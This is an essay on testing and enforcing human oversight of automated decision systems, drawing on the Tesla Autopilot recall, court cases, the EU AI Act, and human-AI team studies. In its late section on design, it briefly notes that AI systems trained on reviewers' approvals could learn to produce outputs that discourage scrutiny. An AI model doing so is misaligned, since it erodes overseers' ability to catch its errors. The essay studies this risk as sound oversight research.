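A test result can justify a mild consequence but not a severe one. For example, if the pass mark is 60%, catching between 52 and 68 of 100 planted errors is inconclusive, even if the results are independent. The organisation should then lose the legal benefits of human review, because it bears the burden of proof, but the regulator should not fine it for missing the mark.

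Losing the legal benefits of human review is a fitting penalty because it removes only what the organisation gained by claiming, without proof, that its reviewers catch errors. Under the GDPR, for example, an agency whose human review did not count would need a legal basis for fully automated refusals and would have to give claimants extra safeguards. The penalty has no effect where the law gives organisations no benefit for having a reviewer.

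### The Autopilot recall

The longest enforcement case about human supervision concerns Tesla's Autopilot. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator, NHTSA, usually acts after a car is on sale. In August 2021 it began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in 2022, citing the risk of "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision".

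NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. Where they could tell how drivers responded, 82% did not brake or braked only in the last second. Investigators also found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for paying attention, and that, compared with other manufacturers, Tesla combined a "weak driver engagement system" with assistance that drivers could use very freely.

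This is strong evidence that drivers were missing hazards, but it cannot provide a detection rate, because crash files leave out every error that a driver corrected. NHTSA also did not know Autopilot's crash rate, since Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. The agency relied on a pattern of crashes that it judged attentive drivers could have avoided. Some attentive drivers might have crashed too, as they did in Volvo's experiments, although the drivers in those experiments often had less time to react.

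On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. The fix was a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes in five parts:

- an optional setting that turns off both steering and speed control when the driver accidentally overrides the steering, so that the car slows noticeably;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways;
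- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings or receive too many;
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models.

### A remedy without a measured effect

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency's test centre had found no difference between cars with the old and new software in when the warnings began.

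The 20 crashes do not show whether the remedy worked. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes came in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month, which looks like a large improvement. But the later count was preliminary, covered only cars that had installed the update, and did not adjust for how far they had driven.

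NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for better evidence. In a May 2024 letter, it requested the weekly distance driven with and without the remedy, and the number of warnings drivers had received. For individual parts of the remedy, it also asked whether Tesla had tested the design on people and whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of crashes the change would prevent. A regulator should ask these questions before it accepts a remedy.

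NHTSA appears to have published no conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those it recalled. That figure measures how many cars received the software, not whether their drivers catch more errors.

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a remedy works. With 17 crashes a month across its cars, a maker that updated a random half of them one month early would expect only eight or nine crashes in each half if the update did nothing. Even if the update halved crashes, the effect would be hard to distinguish from luck. A test-track experiment would be faster, and a modest effort for a change to two million cars. If 28% of drivers hit an obstacle with the old software, as in Volvo's experiments, and 14% did with the new, researchers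 would need about 130 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress asked the government to act on 43 videos, 17 of them from that year, that seemed to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos suggest that some drivers can still defeat or ignore the safeguards, but they do not show how many do. NHTSA (2026) is also examining Tesla's more capable assistance system, Full Self-Driving, which drivers must still supervise, to see whether it recognises poor visibility and warns drivers in time to respond.

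Outsiders can check little of this. In April 2025, the driver of a 2024 Tesla Model Y died when the car left a Missouri highway. Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance had been on, but blacked out the crash description in the public record (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*).

A fix may not work, whether it changes human review or software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a software fix meant to stop Waymo's driverless cars from breaking the rules around school buses. Most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to CBT News. An order to improve human review should therefore state what the organisation must measure, by when, and what happens if the result is no better.

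### What courts and California have done

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. His Tesla went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025).

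Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The judge largely rejected the argument that only the driver could be to blame. On 1 August 2025, the jury found the driver, McGee, 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Tesla's (2026) quarterly report to investors. Tesla's share is about $243 million, which is 33% of the compensation plus all of the punitive damages.

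The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed in March. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the award or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (the Chinese technology site 快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The three states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

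The verdict gives carmakers a financial reason to design for distracted drivers, but it does not specify how many lapses a monitor must catch. Settlements provide even less guidance. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Because of the settlement, a jury will not decide whether Tesla misled drivers about how much supervision the car needed.

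California used its power over sales to change how Tesla marketed its driver-assistance systems. After an administrative judge ruled on the marketing in December 2025, the state was ready to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days. It dropped the plan in February 2026, once Tesla had stopped using the Autopilot name in California and made clearer when Full Self-Driving needs supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). The state could also have required Tesla to test, with an experiment, whether the new wording makes drivers more attentive.

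### What the AI Act's penalties could reach

Once Article 14 applies, a provider that breaches it can be fined under Article 99 of the AI Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Deployers face the same maximum fines if they breach their own duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so an immigration department or benefits agency might pay nothing.

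Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can demand a system's documentation and test data. They can order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under Article 82, they can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This may be the easier way to act against poor oversight, because the authority would have to prove a risk but not a breach of Article 14.

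A fine for ineffective oversight would be much harder to defend than one for a missing stop button or missing training records. Suppose an authority finds that recruiters using a hiring system catch 60% of its errors. The provider can reply that Article 14 sets no minimum rate and that the employer gave its recruiters too little time. The employer can reply that it trained them exactly as the provider instructed. If the provider followed a harmonised standard that set no minimum either, its design would also be presumed to comply. A court would then have to decide for the first time, after the event, whether 60% was enough. An authority with a small budget will probably pursue the easier cases instead.

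The American experience suggests that enforcement without a pass mark is slow and depends on proof of danger. NHTSA had no standard for driver monitoring, and it took 28 months and a review of hundreds of crashes to reach a recall. The agency has to stop when it cannot demonstrate enough danger. In July 2026, it closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). With a pass mark for oversight, an authority could act on a failed test before anyone was hurt.

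### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, attention centred more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they were using.

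The Autopilot recall reflects some of the same thinking. Tesla's recall report described the defect as controls that might not prevent "driver misuse", and part of the remedy suspends the driver from using the feature. But NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which matters for liability because a company that can predict that people will stop paying attention can design for it or decide not to sell the feature.

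A detection rate makes an overseer's mistakes foreseeable. If an agency knows its caseworkers catch 70% of errors in the 12 minutes it allows them, it knows they will miss 30%. When a claimant loses money because of a missed error, the agency should pay, because it chose the system, the workload and the acceptable rate of error. Employers in many countries already have to pay for their employees' negligence, so an overseer mainly risks discipline or public blame.

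Before disciplining someone, an employer should find out whether others would have done better. The immigration department could plant a disguised copy of Kémy Adé's file among the cases of 20 other officers. If 12 of them approved it, the fault would lie mainly in the process. If all 20 caught the error, the department would have a reason to look at the individual officer.

Overseers' poor average detection of errors should not excuse everything an individual overseer does. A Tesla driver in Texas who hit a house and killed a woman had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Other drivers' attentiveness is irrelevant to that conduct. Overseers who face no liability may also take less care, especially private drivers, whom no employer supervises. The *Benavides* verdict avoids this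 risk by leaving most of the fault with the driver while still making the manufacturer pay for its part.

### The incentive not to test

The main objection to shifting liability is that it would punish organisations for measuring. A test showing that reviewers miss 30% of errors would help anyone who sues, and a company that had never tested would have no such record to hand over. Litigants do seek test records. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in a Florida case about a fatal crash asked the court to end the case in the family's favour because Tesla had allegedly withheld records of underbody impact tests.

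A hypothetical company faces 100 claims a year, each worth €50,000. Without test results, claimants win 20% of the time and the company pays €1 million. If tests show that its overseers are poor at catching errors, claimants win 60% of the time and it pays €3 million. A company that expects a bad result therefore saves €2 million a year by not testing, plus the price of the test.

A legal presumption can reverse this. If an organisation relied on human review but had no valid test, the court would presume that the review was inadequate and that adequate review would have caught the error. The organisation could still try to prove otherwise. If claimants then won 80% of cases against untested companies, not testing would cost the same company €4 million. Testing would save it €1 million a year, less the price of the test, and more if the test led it to improve its oversight.

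European law has come close to this. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a provider's fault had caused harm, including where the system's design did not allow effective oversight. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence on request, but a company that never ran a test has no results to disclose. The directive covers injury and property damage but not the loss of a benefit or a job.

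A company could run a small, easy test just to escape the presumption, so only a test that follows the regulator's rules should count. The company should also be able to escape it by showing that no reasonable reviewer could have caught the error, for example because the file contained nothing that contradicted it.

Lawmakers could also protect organisations that test honestly. If a company reports a poor result promptly and starts to fix the problem, a regulator could agree not to fine it for the result. The AI Act already requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. This protection should not extend to compensation claims. If the law kept test results secret from claimants, more companies might test, but the people harmed would lose their best evidence.

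A presumption helps only people who sue, and many applicants never learn that a machine's error decided their case. So for high-risk uses, regulators would have to require the test directly and run some of it themselves. A company would then gain nothing by avoiding the test, because the regulator would have the results anyway.

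## Deciding what to do when overseers fail the test

When reviewers fail a test, the organisation can no longer count on them to catch the system's errors. It cannot decide from the result alone whether to remove the reviewers, switch off the system or change how the two work together. Some authors take poor results as a reason to let the system decide alone, and others as a reason not to use it at all. The right choice depends largely on how much harm the system would do with nobody checking it.

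### AI alone compared with AI and a person

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human oversight.

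Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07). If only performance mattered, it would on average have been better to use just the person or just the AI, whichever did better alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does when confirming or changing a refusal.

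An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone), covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, finding 1,955 results in 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real.

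In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They scored the answers against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Diagnoses got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help.

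The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both judgments were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both of them, the AI's agreement adds almost no evidence, but the radiologist becomes more certain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best arrangement sends most patients either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

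Trials of language models have had similar results. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and adding a person has tended to lower performance on such tasks.

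### The case against requiring a human in the loop

If the AI alone is more accurate than the AI and a reviewer together, a law that requires a reviewer causes errors. Opponents of such laws add that reviewers who catch little give the public false assurance and take the blame when the system fails, as Green and Elish have argued. Reviewers also cost money. In the imaginary housing-benefit agency, caseworkers spend 20,000 hours a year reviewing refusals, and the agency could spend those hours on appeals or better testing.

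Three specialists at Amazon's cloud division, including a director in the office of its chief information security officer, make part of this case in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026). The paper summarises the company's reply to a US government request for advice on securing AI agents. They warn that if every action needs approval, the volume can overwhelm reviewers, and approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate". They add that liability then shifts to people who have been "placed in a position to fail".

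AWS would start with a person deciding on high-consequence actions, such as payments or changes to valuable data. The organisation would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the records were good for long enough, the organisation could let the agent take that type of action first and have a person review it afterwards, and eventually give the agent full autonomy. It could also reverse these steps. Software outside the agent would enforce permanent limits on the most dangerous actions.

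Under this plan, a reviewer who approves everything produces a record of perfect agreement, so the agent appears to have earned its autonomy. The third part of the record, what actually happened, guards against this only where errors come to light. An organisation should therefore show that its reviewers catch planted errors before it treats their agreement as evidence about the agent.

Amazon also sells an alternative to human checking. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* that the company launched Greenlight in December 2026 to check agents' behaviour by automated reasoning. AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The figure is closer to 37% if the errors are independent. A person who checked every step and caught 70% of the errors would raise it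 to 74%, so about one run in four would still contain an uncaught error.

Automated checks work well for rules that someone can write down precisely, such as a spending limit. They would not have helped Kémy Adé much, because no simple rule distinguishes a real job description from an invented one. To catch such errors, an organisation still needs a person or another system to compare the output with the evidence.

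### How the same finding supports opposite policies

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said, "We should stop training radiologists now" (quoted in Agarwal et al.). He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years. On this view, a reviewer who adds nothing should be removed. Green, who wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, argues instead that an agency should not use the system if its overseers cannot do their job, because the safeguard that was supposed to justify the system is missing.

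Each conclusion also depends on something that testing the overseers can't show. Hinton's conclusion holds only if the system is safe enough without overseers. That may be true of a very accurate diagnostic tool, but not of the Detroit police's facial recognition, which the police chief said was wrong 96% of the time. Green's conclusion holds only if the alternative to using the system is better. If a hospital refuses to use an AI that is more accurate than most of its radiologists, its patients get worse diagnoses.

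Green would also keep algorithms out of some decisions altogether, even if they were more accurate than people. Anyone who wants to automate such a decision has to answer the objection on moral grounds.

### Which reasons for keeping a person survive

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of a "MABA-MABA trap" (short for "men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers answer worries about an algorithm by adding a person without considering how the two will work together. But the paper also identifies jobs besides correcting errors, which a test of detection rates doesn't measure. A person may justify a decision, protect the dignity of someone it affects, take responsibility for it or slow the process down.

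Some people object on grounds of dignity to a machine deciding whether they keep their home, however accurate the machine is. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision and has proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Green also cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

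Neither view supports keeping a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Huq's right concerns the quality of the machine, and Binns's view requires someone to weigh the claimant's circumstances, which this reviewer does not do. Telling claimants that a person considered their case would also mislead them. Where the law reserves a decision for human judgement, an official should either decide it without the AI system's recommendation or hear the claimant and have the power to change the result.

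A reviewer who did not work out the decision can only explain it by repeating the system's account, which may be wrong. An official who knows the rules can still help a claimant by telling them what evidence would change the result, but the official can do this without approving every case beforehand.

Hearing appeals is the reason for keeping human overseers that a failed test weakens least. An appeal identifies one case and often the error in it, so the officer does not have to search for rare mistakes among thousands of correct outputs. Adé's lawyer, for example, could point to job duties that Adé had never claimed. But appeals help only people who notice an error and have the time to contest it, and appeal officers may defer to the system too. An organisation should test these officers separately, using appeals whose right answer it knows.

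Someone has to be accountable for a harmful decision, even if nobody could have caught the error. The official who approved the system and its error rate is a better choice than a reviewer with 12 minutes per file, and that official can be accountable without reviewing individual cases.

**Better design.** The reviewers may have failed because their job made success nearly impossible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue this about people who supervise AI agents. These people have to follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions while repeatedly approving prompts, and eventually they stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from earlier research and add some of their own, including:

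- having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's;
- grouping related actions so that the reviewer can judge them together;
- leaving checks that need no judgement to software;
- scheduling breaks and rotating staff between tasks;
- removing targets that reward volume, and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review;
- planting errors, and using missed ones to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

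Some evidence suggests that design matters. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In most of the research, participants got no feedback on how their decisions turned out. When they received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone, but with explanations and no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of an AI's advice had a large effect on how accurately physicians read radiology cases. The standard format raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 11.8.

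A plausible remedy can still fail. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, having participants form a view first did not work. The possibility of a better design is therefore a good reason to redesign and retest, but not to rely on the old design in the meantime. Each failed redesign also weakens that reason.

If an agency dismisses its reviewers, it may later have nobody with the skill to take over from the system, audit it or hear appeals. This is a serious risk, but keeping them on to approve the system's outputs is a poor way to prevent it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its failures. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer", and recommend that staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. An agency that finds its reviewers catch almost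 nothing can end the review and still follow this advice.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the claim that oversight will become obsolete as AI systems learn to do what people want. Developers often train systems on human approval, and tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. A system trained on their approvals could learn to produce outputs that discourage scrutiny. An organisation whose reviewers have failed a test should therefore stop its provider from training on their approvals.

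### A procedure for choosing

An organisation has five main options after a failed test, and each requires different evidence:

| Option | When it makes sense | What the organisation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the review and retest | The cause is known and fixable, such as too little time per case | The new review passes on fresh cases |
| Narrow the system's use | The missed errors are concentrated in cases that staff can identify beforehand | Review of the remaining cases passes |
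| Add a second check | The second checker catches errors that the first one misses | The two checks pass together on the same planted errors |
| Let the system decide alone | The system's own errors do acceptably little harm | Audits, appeals and the power to switch the system off all work |
| Stop using the system | No arrangement that includes it is safe enough | Whatever replaces it does better |

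The following steps lead to one of them:

1. **Stop relying on the review.** Treat the system's outputs as unreviewed from the day of the failed result. If unreviewed outputs would do too much harm, switch to the fallback while the investigation continues.
2. **Find out what failed.** Recheck the answer key, break down the missed errors by kind, and find out whether reviewers lacked time, information, authority or motivation. If the result was merely inconclusive, run a larger test.
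3. **Compare every realistic arrangement on the same cases.** These include people alone, the system alone, both together, and a split in which each handles different cases. Use the regulator's harm ratio, and the unfavourable end of each confidence interval.
4. **Discard any arrangement that leaves too many serious errors**, even if its average is good.
5. **Check whether law or ethics reserves the decision for a person.** If so, discard the system alone as well.
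6. **Choose the least harmful arrangement that remains**, and count its cost and delay. If reviewers are part of it, they must pass a new test before anyone relies on them.
7. **If no arrangement with the system remains, stop using it.**

The third step should include dividing the task between people and AI, because this may work better than having them decide jointly. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. That comparison was across studies and was not randomized, so other features of the experiments may explain the difference. The radiology results also support dividing the task.

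When the system decides alone, people must still control the system as a whole. A named official answers for its results, auditors check random samples, and someone has the authority to switch it off. Regulators can also deliberately stop relying on an overseer, as the UN did in June 2026 with rules for cars that need no supervising driver.

### Fake reviews: the system alone does best

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same screen design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. Two of the tasks had opposite results. The error counts here assume 10,000 cases:

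| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right, 2,700 errors | 55% right, 4,500 errors | 69% right, 3,100 errors |
| Identifying birds | 73% right, 2,700 errors | 81% right, 1,900 errors | 90% right, 1,000 errors |

Suppose a booking website uses this AI to hide fake reviews, and its staff have the final say. Staff using the AI make fewer errors than people working alone, but they still make 3,100 per 10,000 reviews, 400 more than the AI makes by itself. The website has decided to accept at most 3,000, and only the AI alone meets that limit. No law requires a person to make the decision, and the website can restore a hidden review, so it should let the AI decide.

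It would need a different kind of audit, though. Having staff who are right 55% of the time recheck a sample would be almost useless. The auditor should instead use booking and payment records, which show whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. Checking 1,000 reviews this way would measure the AI's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Appeals also work because a guest can send a receipt that neither the AI nor the staff had seen.

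If the website considers hiding a genuine complaint much worse than showing a fake one, it should also measure the two errors separately before removing its staff.

The same procedure keeps the person in the bird task, because removing them would increase the errors from 1,000 to 2,700, even though the AI is just as accurate as in the hotel task. A rule based only on the AI's accuracy would lead to the same decision in both tasks, which would be wrong for one of them.

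### Benefit refusals: neither is safe enough

Suppose the imaginary housing-benefit agency retests its caseworkers two years after launch. They now catch 30% of the system's wrongful refusals, down from 70%, and still overturn 3% of the correct ones. As before, 8,000 of the system's 100,000 recommended refusals a year are wrong, and the regulator allows no more than 4,000 to remain.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals a year | Within the limit? |
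|---|---|---|
| System alone | 8,000 | No |
| Current review | 5,600 | No |
| Current review, but caseworkers decide claims involving exceptions unaided | 4,940 | No |
| Review by two caseworkers who both see the recommendation | 4,760 | No |
| Caseworkers decide without the system | 2,800 | Yes |

The caseworkers failed the test, but letting the system decide alone would be the most harmful arrangement in the table. The caseworkers prevent 2,400 wrongful refusals and cause 2,760 wrongful payments. A wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, so their review still does far more good than harm.

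Narrowing the system's use to exclude claims that involve exceptions to the rules helps a little. These claims account for 1,200 of the 8,000 errors, and caseworkers now miss 1,080 of those. Before launch, caseworkers working without the system wrongly refused 35% of the claims that the system got wrong. At that rate, they would wrongly refuse 420 of these 1,200 claims, 660 fewer than now, but the total would still be above the limit.

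The table assumes that a second caseworker would catch only 15% of the wrongful refusals the first missed, because both see the same file and the same wrong recommendation. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues, about doctors and language models, that a second reader adds safety only if the two do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If the second caseworker caught 30%, 3,920 wrongful refusals would remain, just within the limit. The second check would also raise wrongful payments to about 5,400.

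A redesigned review would have to catch at least 50% of the errors, or 57% if the system's error rate is at the top of its measured range. That may be possible, since the caseworkers once caught 70%. The agency should stop using the system's recommendations for refusals until a new test confirms it.

Deciding every claim without the system would take 38,000 more hours a year, which the agency may not have at once. In the 20,000 hours it now spends on review, staff could decide about 34,000 of the 100,000 claims without the system. If the agency could pick claims that contained 46% of the system's errors, this would prevent as many wrongful refusals as the failing review of all 100,000. The argument that poor review wastes money is therefore sound here if the agency can predict reasonably well which claims the system gets wrong. But 5,600 wrongful refusals would remain, so this could only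 be a temporary measure.

The 35% figure is also two years old, and the caseworkers may have lost skill since then. If they now wrongly refuse more than half of these claims when working without the AI, going back to unaided decisions would not meet the limit either. The agency should test them again as it makes the switch. It cannot stop deciding claims, because people are waiting for help with their rent. If no arrangement met the limit, the agency would have to use the least harmful one, tell claimants about the risk and agree a deadline for improvement with the regulator.

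The agency could keep using the system to approve claims, provided audits show that few of the payments are wrong. Only the remaining claims would go to caseworkers, who would not see a recommendation but could guess that the system had recommended refusal. To prevent this, the agency could mix in randomly selected claims that the system would have approved, much as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with requests for advances. If it added one such claim for every four others, caseworkers would decide 25,000 more claims a year, which would take about 14,600 hours.
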